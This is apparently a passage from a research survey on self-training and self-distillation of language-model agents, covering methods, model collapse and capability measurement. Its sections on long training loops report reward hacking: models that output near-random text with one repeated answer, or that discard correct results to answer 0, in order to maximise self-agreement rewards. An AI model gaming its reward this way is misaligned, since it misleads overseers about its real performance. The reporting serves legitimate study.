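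Light and colleagues explain that learning to describe actions also changes how the model acts, because the same weights produce both the descriptions and the actions. To predict an explanation, the model has to draw on its internal representation of the attempt, so training alters that representation too. To check this, they had another model, GPT-6 Astra, label the steps in a fixed set of attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates, 32% of the correct steps had become more probable, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. With GRPO, the shares were about equal, at 44% and 45%.

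The content of the explanations also matters. When the prompt was to explain how a successful attempt could have been more direct, the trained agent took 13% fewer turns, although nothing in training penalised length.

The model did not need the final test result to write useful explanations. A model that wrote them without knowing whether its repair had passed also reached 49.2%. It still had outside evidence, because the record included error messages and the results of tests that the agent had run itself. Light and colleagues describe the method as working without a verifier, but they used one to choose the training problems, keeping only the 767 that the untrained model had solved at least once and failed at least once in three attempts. They did this to help GRPO, which needs such mixed results, but the selection may also have helped their own method.

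### A teacher that has seen the feedback

The methods described so far turn a critique into text for the agent to copy. Self-distillation with privileged information instead trains the student to match the predictions of a teacher, which is the same model but with access to feedback on the student's attempt.

The loss can measure the gap between them with the KL divergence, which appeared earlier in the derivation of ReST-EM. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the possible next tokens $v$, it is

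$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and large when $p$ gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under $q$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value.

The student writes an attempt $y$ at task $x$, and the teacher then re-reads it with feedback $f$. One common form of the loss adds up the divergence at every position:

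$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $\bar\theta$ stands for the teacher's weights, which the gradient step treats as fixed.

Take a search query of two tokens, "bird flight", and suppose the feedback is that the ranking should have included speeds in a dive. At the first position, student and teacher both give "bird" a probability of 0.9 and "animal" 0.1, so the divergence is zero. At the second, the student gives "flight" 0.8 and "dive" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

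$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 1.66 - 0.30 = 1.36$$

The whole loss comes from the second token. Training moves probability from "flight" to "dive", so the student learns about a word it did not write. If the student gave each word a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.51.

Hübotter and colleagues call their version self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). The log ratio described in the first section compares teacher and student on one token. SDPO's loss averages that ratio over all possible tokens and reverses the sign. SDPO doesn't need a written critique, since its teacher can use program errors and successful attempts at the same task from the same batch.

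Online experiential learning (OEL), another method from 2026, instead fills the teacher's context with lessons drawn from records of earlier interactions. The model writes down lessons that might apply elsewhere, and the student learns to act as if it had read them. The outside evidence is whatever the environment returned in those interactions. The lessons are removed after training, and the process can repeat with the improved model, as SDPO's can.

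### When almost every attempt fails

SDPO depends heavily on those successful attempts. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on labelling financial terms in company filings. SDPO did much worse when they sampled one attempt per problem instead of eight, which left the teacher with only the feedback when that attempt failed. An error message can indicate a failure without identifying the decision that caused it.

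Reflection-enhanced self-distillation (RESD) adds a step between the feedback and the teacher. After each failure, the model writes a reflection that traces the error to a decision. It also adds general lessons to a list called a playbook, and notes whether existing entries helped or misled the attempt. The program deletes entries that have done at least as much harm as good. The teacher receives the reflection, the playbook, the raw feedback and any earlier solution to the same problem, while the student receives only the problem.

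Zhang and colleagues follow one problem through four updates. The model had to write a program, in an unfamiliar language, that accepts any sequence of coloured symbols containing blue, red, blue, red. Its first program referred to a state that did not exist and passed no test cases. The second passed 84% but wrongly rejected sequences that began with a colour other than blue. The third fixed this and passed 96%, but it looped endlessly on empty input. The fourth passed every test. By then, the playbook covered when to skip a symbol and when to reject the sequence.

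Across problems of this kind, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.4% fully correct programs. SDPO raised this to 1.0% and RESD to 35.8%. RESD's gains on the other tasks were smaller. On two sets of problems about simulating bouncing objects, it reached 4.3% and 7.3%, compared with 1.0% and 2.0% for SDPO. On the financial labels, the untrained model scored 39.3%, SDPO 40.9% and RESD 53.7%, but a variant of SDPO that also trained on its own successes reached 50.3%.

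The main comparison apparently gave SDPO one attempt per problem, without the successful examples it relies on. This makes it a fair test of learning from failure, but not a good one of SDPO as designed. On the financial task, though, SDPO with written reflections and one attempt per problem also beat ordinary SDPO with eight attempts.

Removing the reflections cut the average share of test cases passed on the colour problems from 77% to 51%, but lowered the score on the financial labels by only about one point. So the written critiques helped most where the model rarely succeeded. All the reflections were based on real test results, and any error in interpreting those results would have given the teacher false information.

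RESD improved faster than GRPO at first, even though it used one attempt per problem and GRPO used eight. On the easier bouncing-object problems, RESD later got worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest using RESD until the model succeeds fairly often and then switching to GRPO.

### A teacher's preferences may not predict success

The loss relies on the teacher being better than the student at predicting which token should come next. Xia, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption for agents in *From Scoring to Acting*. They collected eight attempts at each of 400 household and shopping tasks and found points where attempts with an identical start took different actions. They then gave the model written advice on the relevant skills and measured which action it rated more probable. This was the action that more often led to success in only 51.5% of cases, about the same as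 chance.

The teacher in this test had general advice but no feedback on the particular attempt, so the result doesn't carry over directly to SDPO or RESD. But it shows that extra information can change a model's preferences without improving them.

Xia and colleagues therefore have the teacher act when every attempt at a task fails. Their method returns to a point the student had reached and lets the teacher, which has the advice, continue from there. It keeps the continuation only if it completes the task, which restores the outside check used in Re-ReST. The student learns to prefer the teacher's action at the point where the two diverged, then to imitate the teacher's remaining actions. Xia and colleagues report success rates up to 29.7 points above the best competing method on household tasks and up to 5.4 points above on WebShop.

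### Which gains survive a common test?

Papers on self-distillation often report gains of this size, but most copy their competitors' scores from earlier papers. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (*More Methods, Better Agents?*, 2026) instead ran ten self-distillation methods themselves, along with plain GRPO. They trained Qwen models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on household tasks, simulated science experiments, search questions and WebShop, for a total of 132 training runs across 12 settings.

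Every method beat GRPO in at least one of the 12 settings, but none did so in all of them. Only two had a higher average score than GRPO's 49.7. PCSD, which adds a self-distillation term to the loss, averaged 54.3, and AgentOPSD, which uses the teacher to adjust the credit each action receives, averaged 51.3. The method of Xia and colleagues was among the eight that averaged lower. With the smallest model, it scored 57.0% on household tasks, twice GRPO's 28.5%, but ended at 1.1% on WebShop, where GRPO reached 70.8%.

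Even the two successful averages depend heavily on one setting, household tasks with the 2-billion-parameter model, where PCSD scored 72.3% and GRPO 28.5%. Without that setting, PCSD's average lead over GRPO falls from 4.6 points to about one, and AgentOPSD's lead disappears. Seven of the ten methods beat GRPO there, so self-distillation may really help a small model that seldom succeeds. But Zhong and colleagues trained each method only once per setting and repeated only the final test, eight times, so GRPO's low score may just reflect an unlucky training run.

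Some narrower gains look more consistent. On search questions, the ICSD method scored highest with both smaller models. With the smallest, it answered 39.4% correctly, compared with 32.4% for GRPO, while two other methods did no better than the untrained model. However, ICSD's 4-billion-parameter model scored zero on WebShop.

GRPO+OPSD, which adds a self-distillation loss to GRPO, ranked first on WebShop at all three model sizes. But in the version tested, the teacher's scores did not affect the direction of the added training step, so the teacher's privileged knowledge can't be what helped the agent.

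Final scores also hid some large swings during training. On household tasks with the 4-billion-parameter model, AgentOPSD reached 60% by step 35, stayed below 5% from step 45 to step 70, and finished at 79%. A developer who had stopped training between steps 45 and 70 would have drawn the opposite conclusion about AgentOPSD. Nine of the 132 runs ended at least 20 points below their own best score.

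Self-distillation also needed more training time than GRPO in 112 of 120 comparisons, and in 58 of those it scored lower too. When AgentOPSD was given only as much training time as GRPO, its average on household tasks fell from 68.1% to 37.6%, below GRPO's 58.1%. PCSD also lost its lead on WebShop when training time was equal.

Zhong and colleagues did not test SDPO, OEL, RESD, CAFT or training on explanations alone. Their results are still a reason to doubt gains shown in only a few settings, especially those for RESD, where most of the benefit appears on one unusual task. The results are less informative about whether critiques can replace a reward, because the ten methods were compared with GRPO on tasks where a program could score every attempt, and a developer with such a program needs critiques least.

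## What goes wrong when the loop runs for many rounds?

Most of the training loops described so far ran for three rounds or fewer. A longer loop can fail in three ways. The model's outputs can lose variety, the model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes, and it can become a worse teacher for its successor. A remedy for one failure may not help with the others, and some remedies make another failure worse.

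### How variety disappears without any bad judgement

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that a model can deteriorate just because its training data come from earlier models. Researchers call this model collapse. In the simplest example, we draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. We then draw 100 numbers from the new distribution, fit again, and so on.

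The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. They lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too small on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2\right] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\right)\sigma_t^2$$

The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1% per generation, and after 50 generations it is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ of the original. Most runs lose more variance than this, and the median run keeps only about 36%, because a few runs whose variance happens to grow raise the average. The distribution's mean also drifts, since nothing corrects it when a sample's mean is off by chance.

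Rare outputs can vanish from a language model in a similar way. Suppose a search agent uses an unusual but helpful approach, such as searching in another language, in about one of every 1,000 attempts. A batch of 2,000 attempts has about a 14% chance of not including it. A model that depended entirely on that batch would never use the approach again, so later batches would not include it either.

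Larger batches slow the loss of variance. With 10,000 numbers per generation instead of 100, the expected variance falls by only 0.5% over 50 generations. So sampling error alone should not reduce an agent's variety much over a few rounds on several thousand trajectories. In daVinci-Agency, a single unfiltered round halved GLM-4.6's average score, which is much too fast a decline for sampling error to explain. Bad trajectories in the training set are a more likely cause.

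### Real data, old data and filters

One remedy is to keep some real data in every generation. If ten of the 100 numbers are always fresh draws from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its starting value. Even one fresh draw in 100 stops the decline at about 66%.

Another remedy is to accumulate data instead of replacing them. Each generation adds 100 new numbers to all the earlier ones, including the first real sample, and the next distribution is fitted to the whole collection. The new numbers then make up a smaller share each time, and the expected loss in generation $k$ is only $1/(100k^2)$ of the current variance. Even after endless generations, the expected variance is

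$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{100k^2}\right) \approx 0.984$$

of the original. The price is that old data never leave. In an agent loop, the collection would go on including the first model's clumsy searches, and training would keep teaching the agent to imitate them.

Filtering can keep bad outputs out of the training set, but it does not preserve variety. If a judge keeps only the higher half of the numbers, the variance falls by 64% in one generation, far more than sampling error removes. The developers may want this if the lower half is bad. This loss of variance also explains why training only on successes quickly made outputs less varied in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

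An agent loop also differs from the bell curve because fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained model that keeps much of what the batch leaves out, whereas the fitted curve depends entirely on its latest sample. ReST-EM adds further protection by starting each round from the original pretrained model.

The example also assumes that the original distribution is worth preserving. A search agent's first attempts are often poor, and training is meant to move the agent away from them. The closest thing to real data would be records of people searching, but many agent loops instead use answer keys or test results, which filter the training set but add no new examples to it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, add that nobody yet knows how far the findings on collapse apply to reinforcement learning, which does not directly imitate a model's outputs.

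### Why a score can rise while quality falls

Variety can disappear even with a perfect judge. With an imperfect judge, the score can also rise while the quality of the answers falls. Suppose a judge gives a search agent's answer one point for each reference. The first three references each raise the answer's true quality by one point, but every further one adds clutter and lowers it by half a point. With three references, the score and the quality are both 3. With nine, the score is 9 and the quality is back to 0.

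Early in training, the score is a good guide to quality because most answers have too few references. Training on the highest-scoring answers then brings the model to a point where adding references makes its answers worse, but the score keeps rising. A mild version of this happened in ReST, where human raters preferred the variant with one Grow step even though the reward continued to rise with more Grow steps.

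Shafayat and colleagues studied a simple judge, a majority vote over the model's own answers. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, uses no answer key. It samples 32 answers to each mathematics problem and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one. It then updates the model by online reinforcement learning and uses the updated model for the next vote.

A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained this way on three sets of problems and tested on others. At its best, it scored about twice as high as before training. With two of the training sets, it matched the peak of a model trained with the correct answers. With the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving.

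The reward jumped just as the accuracy collapsed. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This strategy earns the maximum reward because a model that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a stranger case. A 3-billion-parameter model, trained on science problems with the same kind of reward, had to find the mass of sucrose in a solution and the top speed of a wheel. Its reasoning reached the correct results, 68.4 g and $\tau_0/k$, so it could evidently still solve the problems, but training had taught it to discard those results and give 0 as the final answer to both. It got the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

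A less extreme failure can happen on a single question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training on majority votes pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model answers "golden eagle" in 40% of attempts and spreads the rest over several other birds, "golden eagle" wins the vote in every round, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer.

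### Stopping early, fixing the labels and choosing easier problems

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and found that accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other test sets. A small set like this can therefore help decide when to stop, but it cannot make the model improve for longer.

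They also tried fixing the labels in advance, using votes from the original model. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing the vote, and training stayed stable with about the same peak accuracy. In a third approach, they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by how often the model was right or by how often it agreed with itself. This prevented the collapse for three passes through the data, and accuracy was about as high as when training on the full set with correct answers.

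The model also did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on just 30 competition problems. Its attempts at each problem soon all gave the same answer, so training had almost nothing left to change. With a large dataset, the model keeps encountering new problems on which its attempts give different answers, so training keeps pushing it toward a shortcut.

A larger study, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), has since found that other methods that take rewards from the model itself also improve it at first and later make it worse. This happened with majority voting and with all the rewards for confidence it tested, such as rewarding the model for giving high probability to its own words. When the decline began depended mainly on whether the starting model tended to be confident when it was right, and much less on the training settings.

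He and colleagues found that small datasets prevented collapse, even when the initial majority answer to every question was wrong. They suggest using the step at which a model collapses as a low-compute test of how much it would gain from training with correct answers. They did not see the same decline with rewards from tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, although they call that evidence preliminary. Their analysis does not cover judges that write general critiques, like the one in Self-Rewarding Language Models, so it does not show that such judges must fail in the same way.

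### Why wrong votes do so little harm at first

The success of majority voting is surprising because a vote can only return an answer the model already favours. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain it by looking at a whole batch instead of one problem. All the problems in a batch contribute to a single change in the model's weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that problem. If the updates from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while those from correct votes add up.

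The case of purely random errors is easy to work out. Let $r$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose each reward is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected reward is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO subtract the group's average reward, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update points in the same direction as it would without the flips, but is 40% as large.

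Wilson and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They computed the cosine between the update from each kind of reward and the update from correct answers, and corrected it for noise from the choice of problems. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, zero means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means the update points away from the correct one. The estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

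| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more flipped by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | not defined | 0.98 |

Flipping labels by length marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses right. At the same error rate, this did far more damage than random flips because every error pushed the model towards shorter responses.

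A judge that writes critiques is likely to have shared biases of this kind. For example, when Yuan and colleagues trained a model on its own scores, its responses more than doubled in length. The learned reward model in the table falls only slightly short of 1, but larger batches would not remove that shortfall, and a loop could add to it in every round. Wilson and colleagues did not test this by training a model on the reward model's scores.

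After 20 training steps with majority votes as the reward, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems had risen by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 points when the reward was based on correct answers. The most common of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training with votes, and 84.5% after training with correct answers. The two models had therefore already begun to diverge, even though the two rewards produced similar updates at each step.

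Errors from successive steps were also slightly aligned and accumulated somewhat faster than they would by chance. Because the runs were short, they explain the early success of majority voting much better than its later collapse.

Wilson and colleagues also disagree with Shafayat and colleagues about fixed labels. They found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current one, but contributed far less of the correct update. Shafayat and colleagues got about the same accuracy from both. The studies used different models, and the first measured individual updates while the second measured accuracy over hundreds of steps. Fixed labels may slow learning a little at first but still be safer for a long run.

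### A student that becomes a worse teacher

Self-distillation has a further weakness. The same model must act without extra information when people use it, and make good predictions with that information when it serves as the teacher in the next round. Ordinary training improves how the model acts without the information, but does not protect its ability to use the information as a teacher.

*ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OEL and SDPO, the two methods from the last section whose teachers receive lessons or feedback. The agents worked on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and TextCraft, a crafting game. In each of three rounds, an agent collected new attempts and wrote a short summary of each for the teacher, with a plan and some mistakes to avoid. After 30 updates, the student became the next teacher.

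The table gives the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 128 unfamiliar household tasks. Before training it was 57.0%.

| Training method | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful attempts | 60.4 | 61.2 | 63.8 |
| SDPO | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| OEL | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |

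OEL looked like a clear success after one round, and a developer who stopped there would have had no warning of the decline that followed. After two more rounds, the agent scored almost 16 points lower than the untrained agent. Plain imitation of successes, the method closest to ReST, improved more slowly and did not collapse here. But on the crafting game, its score fell from 66.0% after the first round to 58.7% after the third, below the starting score of 64.0%.

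ReSAIL, the method of Jin and colleagues, makes two main changes. The first is to train only on the steps where the summary matters most. For each step, they compare the teacher's predictions with the summary, $p$, and without it, $q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

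A step's value is zero when the summary makes no difference. In the bird example, a note that the ranking was for level flight would change the predicted search query a lot and later steps much less, so training would concentrate on the query. On household tasks, the method keeps only the 5% of steps with the highest values. It also averages the loss within each attempt first, so that an attempt with many selected steps does not dominate the update.

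The second change protects the model's use of the summaries. Let $h$ be the history so far and $c$ the summary, and let $S$ and $T$ mark the student and the frozen teacher. Leaving out the averaging over tokens and steps, the retention loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^{S}(\cdot \mid h, c) \,\|\, \pi^{T}(\cdot \mid h, c)\right)$$

Jin and colleagues add a term to the ordinary distillation loss, with a weight of 0.5 on household tasks. It penalises the student if its prediction differs from the teacher's when the student is shown the summary. The student can then change how it acts without the summary, but the penalty discourages it from changing how it responds to the summary.

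### Which part prevents the collapse

Jin and colleagues tested the parts separately on OEL with a 4-billion-parameter model, which began at 39.6% on the unfamiliar tasks.

| Changes to OEL | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 46.1 | 38.5 |
| Selection only | 61.5 | 56.5 | 37.8 |
| Balancing across attempts only | 51.3 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Retention only | 49.0 | 49.7 | 53.9 |
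| Selection and balancing | 60.4 | 58.9 | 45.6 |
| All three | 57.3 | 63.5 | 67.2 |

Selection made the first round much more effective, but the gain had vanished by the third. Retention alone added little at first but kept the agent improving in later rounds. Using both led to better performance than either alone, although the first-round score was about three points lower than with selection and balancing.

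The first-round gain depends on selecting the most sensitive steps, not just fewer steps. When Jin and colleagues kept the other two changes and chose 5% of the steps at random, the agent scored 45.8%, compared with 57.3% for the most sensitive steps and 40.4% for the least sensitive.

Every version of the model was given the same fixed summaries to test whether the teacher had deteriorated. The untrained model scored 49.2% with a summary and 39.6% without one. After three rounds of selection and balancing but no retention, it scored 44.8% with a summary and 45.6% without one, so the summaries no longer helped. With retention, it scored 70.3% with a summary and 67.2% without one.

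This supports the explanation that the model had become a worse teacher, but another comparison complicates it. Jin and colleagues replaced the retention loss with one that kept the student close to the teacher when neither saw a summary. This version scored 65.9% in the third round, only 1.3 points below the full method. So most of the benefit may come from limiting how far the model moves in each round, whatever information it is given. The difference was larger when the models had summaries (70.3% against 62.2%). That might matter in a fourth or fifth round, but nobody ran more than three.

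The decline is unlikely to be due to chance. OEL ended below its first-round score on every test with both model sizes, and SDPO did so on all but one. But the published spreads measure only the variation from repeating the final tests, not the training. The two sets of household tasks also test the same trained agents, so their results are not fully independent. Jin and colleagues used only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, stopped after three rounds, and adapted SDPO to learn from a fixed batch, so results might differ with larger models or continuously refreshed data.

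Some self-distillation loops have run longer without collapsing. For example, Zhou and colleagues' agents improved on household tasks over ten rounds. Jin and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who had found a similar decline and countered it by letting the teacher act with its extra information and training the student on the successful attempts. That method requires access to the environment during training. ReSAIL uses attempts already collected, but it increased the training loop's computing time by 23% on household tasks.

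### Letting the model decide when to stop

If early stopping prevents some of these failures, it matters who decides to stop. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models revise their own system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) and choose when they were finished. The models' weights did not change, so the study cannot show what repeated training does to a model, but it does show how models judge their own revisions without an outside measure of success.

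Each model started with an empty prompt, wrote a new version, tried it in conversations with itself, and either adopted it or declared the work complete. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in some it was asked to make itself happier, and in others it was asked to create a better version of itself. There were 54 runs, three for each model and goal, normally limited to 20 revisions each.

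Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped by themselves in all 18 of their runs. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine, and when Stroganov extended one of its runs, the model was still revising after 101 versions. Across all models, 83% of runs with no assigned goal stopped, compared with 39% of runs where the goal was improvement.

Further revisions did not reliably improve the answers. Stroganov had the models compare answers produced under consecutive versions without knowing which was which, and counted a preference only if it held when the order was reversed. GPT-4o showed no consistent preference in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the older version eight times and the newer one three times. Each model judged its own answers, so these results cover only the differences it could detect.

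No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value, and honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, a shared core that Stroganov describes as stable. However, in 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt lost its vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty at some point. Sometimes this was just compression, as when Claude Sonnet cut its instructions to "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Stroganov measured the text of the prompts and did not test whether behaviour changed with it. He also discloses that Claude, two versions of which were in the study, helped write the paper.

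A self-judging loop can go on too long when models mistake chance results for improvements. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which models explained a revision, assessed a test or declared themselves finished. No note mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance, and no model repeated a test to find out.

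## Does self-training add abilities or only make existing ones more reliable?

An agent's average score can rise because it answers questions it could never answer before, or because it more consistently answers questions it used to get right only sometimes. Either could explain the search agent's six-point gain on Bamboogle. If a training loop only improves consistency, the gains stop once the agent reliably does everything it could already do some of the time. In mathematics, most gains from short training runs seem to come from better consistency. Researchers still disagree about longer runs and about agents with tools.

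### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term sharpening for training that concentrates a model on the responses it already rates most highly. Let $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$ be the score that the original model gives to response $y$. A perfectly sharpened model would always answer with

$$\arg\max_y\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

Huang and colleagues ask why training a model only on its own outputs and verdicts often helps, even though the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that the model cannot gain information it did not already contain. They suggest that models hold knowledge they cannot easily use. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one means searching a vast number of possible texts, and no efficient general method for this is known. Training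 can do part of this search in advance and store the result in the weights.

The simplest self-reward in the study is the log-probability the model assigns to its own response. Across seven models and six tasks, sampling 50 responses and keeping the most probable one often beat the model's ordinary answer, and fine-tuning on responses chosen this way also helped. The search agent's method of choosing the step with the lowest perplexity is much the same, which makes it a little more plausible that the agent would have improved without its ranker.

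Under the theory of Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning on selected responses works if the original model is likely enough to produce good responses that some appear in the samples. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can get around this condition.

### Better at one attempt, worse at many

Researchers usually test for sharpening with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

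$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large $k$, the measure shows how many problems the model can solve at all within a generous budget.

Suppose a model solves each problem in one half of a test 60% of the time and each problem in the other half 4% of the time. Suppose training then raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.5%.

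| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 45% |
| 2 | 46% | 50% |
| 8 | 64% | 52% |
| 64 | 96% | 64% |

Training raises pass@1 by 13 points. But with 64 attempts, the trained model solves far fewer problems than the original model, because it has nearly stopped producing the unusual solutions that the harder half of the problems required.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but slightly lowered its pass@64, from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem.

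### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from answer keys or test cases, with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts per problem rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

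*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that a model given many attempts can succeed by accident when a task has few possible answers. Yue and colleagues had tried to rule this out by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 GSM8K problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test.

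Yue and colleagues also used the base model's pass@256 as an approximate ceiling for the trained models' pass@1, and every algorithm they tested stayed well below it. So even if training only makes existing abilities more reliable, it still has plenty of room to improve a model. These experiments used online training, but filtered self-training should be at least as restricted, since it copies only outputs the model has already produced.

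### The case for new abilities

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training does add abilities. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other work from 2025 in which trained models found solutions that the base model lacked. It also reports experiments on synthetic tasks in which reinforcement learning helped models solve unfamiliar problems if they had first learned the individual skills, but not if they had first learned from complete solutions.

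Reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems it almost never solved before, even if it only makes existing steps more reliable, because small changes in the chance of each step multiply over a long solution. If a problem needs ten correct steps in a row and the model has a 20% chance at each, it succeeds about once in ten million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each chance to 80%, it succeeds 11% of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out a common argument against new abilities, which is that reinforcement learning never introduces a token choice outside the base model's distribution. The example weakens that argument, because every step was already in the distribution but the base model would not have produced the whole solution in any realistic number of attempts. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a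 matter of definition, but the distinction makes little practical difference to anyone using the model.

Most of the recent evidence suggests that short training runs rarely add new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved every one within 64 attempts, and its success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. According to the paper, longer training can also modestly improve reasoning.

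*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates new abilities from gains that arise because the trained model more often finishes its answer before reaching the length limit. It counts a problem as newly solvable only if the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails eight times in a row 66% of the time, so this test should overcount new abilities, yet the paper still finds them rare.

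The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 on GSM8K and lowered pass@32, but reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model raised both. Yue and colleagues also trained pretrained models directly on mathematics, and the base models still overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts grew. The two results may not conflict, because this sometimes took hundreds of attempts and pass@32 allows only 32.

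### An untrained model that seemed to improve

All these comparisons depend on identifying which problems a model could not solve before training, which is easy to get wrong. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, 128 attempts at each of 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The model never solved 25 of them. When they tested the same model again without training it, it solved seven of those 25.

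In each of the seven cases it succeeded exactly once in 128 attempts. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem would fail all 128 attempts 53% of the time, and a researcher would then list the problem as unsolved. In a second set of 128 attempts, the same model would succeed at least once 47% of the time. Nearly half of such "unsolved" problems would therefore appear newly solved, although the model had not changed.

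Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven false gains, but only by luck. Xu and colleagues had 11 separate tests of the untrained model, which gave 110 ordered pairs to compare. On average, 17.6% of the unsolved problems appeared newly solved under the one-success rule and 5.8% under the two-success rule. After self-training, the one-success rule gave between 16.7% and 36.4%. The untrained model's results ranged from zero to 36.4%, so the self-training figures are not evidence of new abilities.

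Losses can be just as misleading. The untrained model took a test of 200 easier problems twice, answering each problem once per run and always choosing the most probable token. On the second run, it missed nine problems it had previously solved and solved six it had previously missed. This happened mostly because the server processed many requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time, the number of answers that switched between right and wrong fell from 16 to four.

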